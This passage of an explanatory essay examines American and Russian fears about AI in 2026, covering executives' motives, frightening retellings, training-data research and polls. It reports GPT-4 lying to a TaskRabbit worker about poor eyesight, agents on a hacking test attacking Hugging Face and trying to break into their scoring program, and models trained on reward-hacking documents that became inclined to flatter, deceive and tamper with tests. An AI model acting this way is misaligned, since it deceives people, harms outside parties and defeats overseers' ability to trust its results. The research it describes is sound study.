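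Anthropic had a financial interest in how the public saw its technology because it was preparing to sell shares on the stock market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that it was also winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow. A general slowdown could help preserve its lead. Karpf, who writes about technology executives' manifestos, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, but he doesn't conclude that the danger is invented. His question is a good one even if Amodei is sincere.

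The marketing theory fits the executives better than it fits Coxon, who insisted that his post was "not a marketing stunt". NDTV reported in September that he had left before his shares in Anthropic vested, so he probably lost money by resigning. Constantin writes that The Next Web found people imitating Coxon's post but no coordinated campaign.

If the warnings were meant to make the public like AI companies, they have not worked. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Investors may react differently. CBS News' *Should people be afraid of AI?* describes a conference where Carol Myers of Scale It Up Ventures said that some people thought the companies wanted their technology to seem irresistibly powerful, but were learning that this also made people afraid to use it.

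Ng, like everyone in this dispute who runs a business, would benefit from winning it. He founded DeepLearning.AI and co-founded Coursera, which both teach people about AI, and The AI Corner reports that he had just raised $100 million for LearnVector, a tutoring company. LeCun was building a new AI company.

Some critics think that Amodei's proposals are too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a reply to Amodei's November essay, thezvi argues that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence by racing there itself. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or some of its lead, for the sake of safety. Thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that requires a sacrifice, but says that at other times it doesn't.

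### Frightening stories about real machines

Some frightening stories about AI describe real events but leave out important facts. In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026), Amanda Gefter examines one that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television. In his version, GPT-4 couldn't solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out robots, so it asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight.

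Gefter calls this "wildly misleading". Researchers were testing whether GPT-4 could do such things, and they gave it a lot of help, including with using the website. GPT-4 did produce the lie about its eyesight, which concerned Harari most, but his audience gasped at a machine that seemed to have thought up the whole scheme by itself. Gefter argues that we can learn more about ourselves than about language models from tales of AI wanting to survive, seize resources and manipulate people.

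Her criticism is useful in judging retellings of the Hugging Face attack. Brumfiel said nobody told the agents to do it, which matches Amodei's account. But a listener should also know that the agents were taking a hacking test, which makes it less surprising that they hacked something. The attack still wasn't harmless, since the company they attacked was not supposed to be part of the test.

The other NPR journalist in the conversation, Scott Detrow, made a weaker comparison. He said that James Cameron had laid it all out, and that if people give AI too much power, it will seize control and come to kill them. Yudkowsky calls this mistake generalising from fictional evidence. But Detrow also said that he had been thinking about *The Terminator* for about two years because of the news. In his case, events seem to have made an old film more frightening, which is the reverse of the popular claim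 about how films affect people's fears.

Some people in the industry are willing to include fiction in the discussion. Fortune (2026) reports that Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind regretted that companies had not talked enough about the risks of the internet and social media when deciding what to invest in. She also suggested looking at apocalyptic science fiction, which repeats the case for "fictional insight".

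### Stories in training data

Stories about evil machines might influence AI models as well as audiences. Companies train language models on text that includes novels and articles about computers that rebel. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei suggested that models could learn from such stories how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way.

Two experiments support the general idea, though neither tested famous films or novels. Nathan Hu and colleagues described the first in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, which Anthropic published in January 2025. Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task, as the agents did when they tried to break into their test's scoring program. Hu and colleagues trained some models on invented documents that said Anthropic's model Claude often cheated,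 and others on documents that said it never did. The documents contained no examples of cheating, but models trained on the first kind still became more inclined to flatter, deceive and occasionally tamper with tests. Further training like that given to commercial models removed the worst of this behaviour.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, published in January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained language models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models score worse on tests of how they would act, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The models were much smaller than the ones companies sell, and the researchers generated the extra documents for the study, so the results don't show how much *2001* has affected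 any product.

If the effect is real, the hopeful scripts that the Future of Life Institute sponsored might do more good as training data than on television. The effect would also matter to newspapers and safety researchers, because a model can learn from their warnings as well as from fiction. But it would not make the danger imaginary, because a machine that attacks people is dangerous even if it learned to do so from stories.

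### What the polls found

Pollsters asked Americans about AI and extinction several times around the time of the 2026 events. The 2025 figures come from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), the Politico poll figures from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), and the ABC poll figures from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Poll of American adults | What it asked about | Result |
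|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025, 1,770 people | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 people | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
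| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

Between 33% and 73% of Americans are therefore worried about extinction, depending on the question. These results are consistent, because someone who thinks there is a one in twenty chance that AI will kill everyone could truthfully say they are concerned and call the risk moderate, but not high.

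None of these polls repeats an earlier one, so they can't show whether the attack on Hugging Face or Coxon's resignation made people more afraid. In October 2025, more than half of Americans already thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. Quinnipiac did repeat a March 2026 question about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% said more harm, little changed from before the attack and the warnings. But people could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer to that question.

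YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Politics may explain this difference better than films do, since Trump has called the warnings a hoax, while liberals and conservatives have had much the same films to watch.

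The size of the political divide depends on the poll. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The Blaze stressed how closely the two sides agreed in the Politico poll, where 17% of each thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But adding those who saw a significant or moderate risk brings the totals to 72% on the left and 61% on the right. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that views of AI didn't closely follow party or age.

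Americans worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents. The CBS poll ranked these concerns in the same order. Jobs also remain a common worry. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) cites Pew surveys in which the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

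In the Yahoo/YouGov survey of October 2025, according to SmarterArticles, 63% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports a similar online survey of 1,800 Russian adults on 3–6 November, in which 59% thought fears of AI getting out of human control were justified and 31% thought them exaggerated. Of those over 60, 68% thought the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. The oldest Russians grew up before *The Terminator* was widely available in their country, so childhood exposure to it can't be why they are the most worried.
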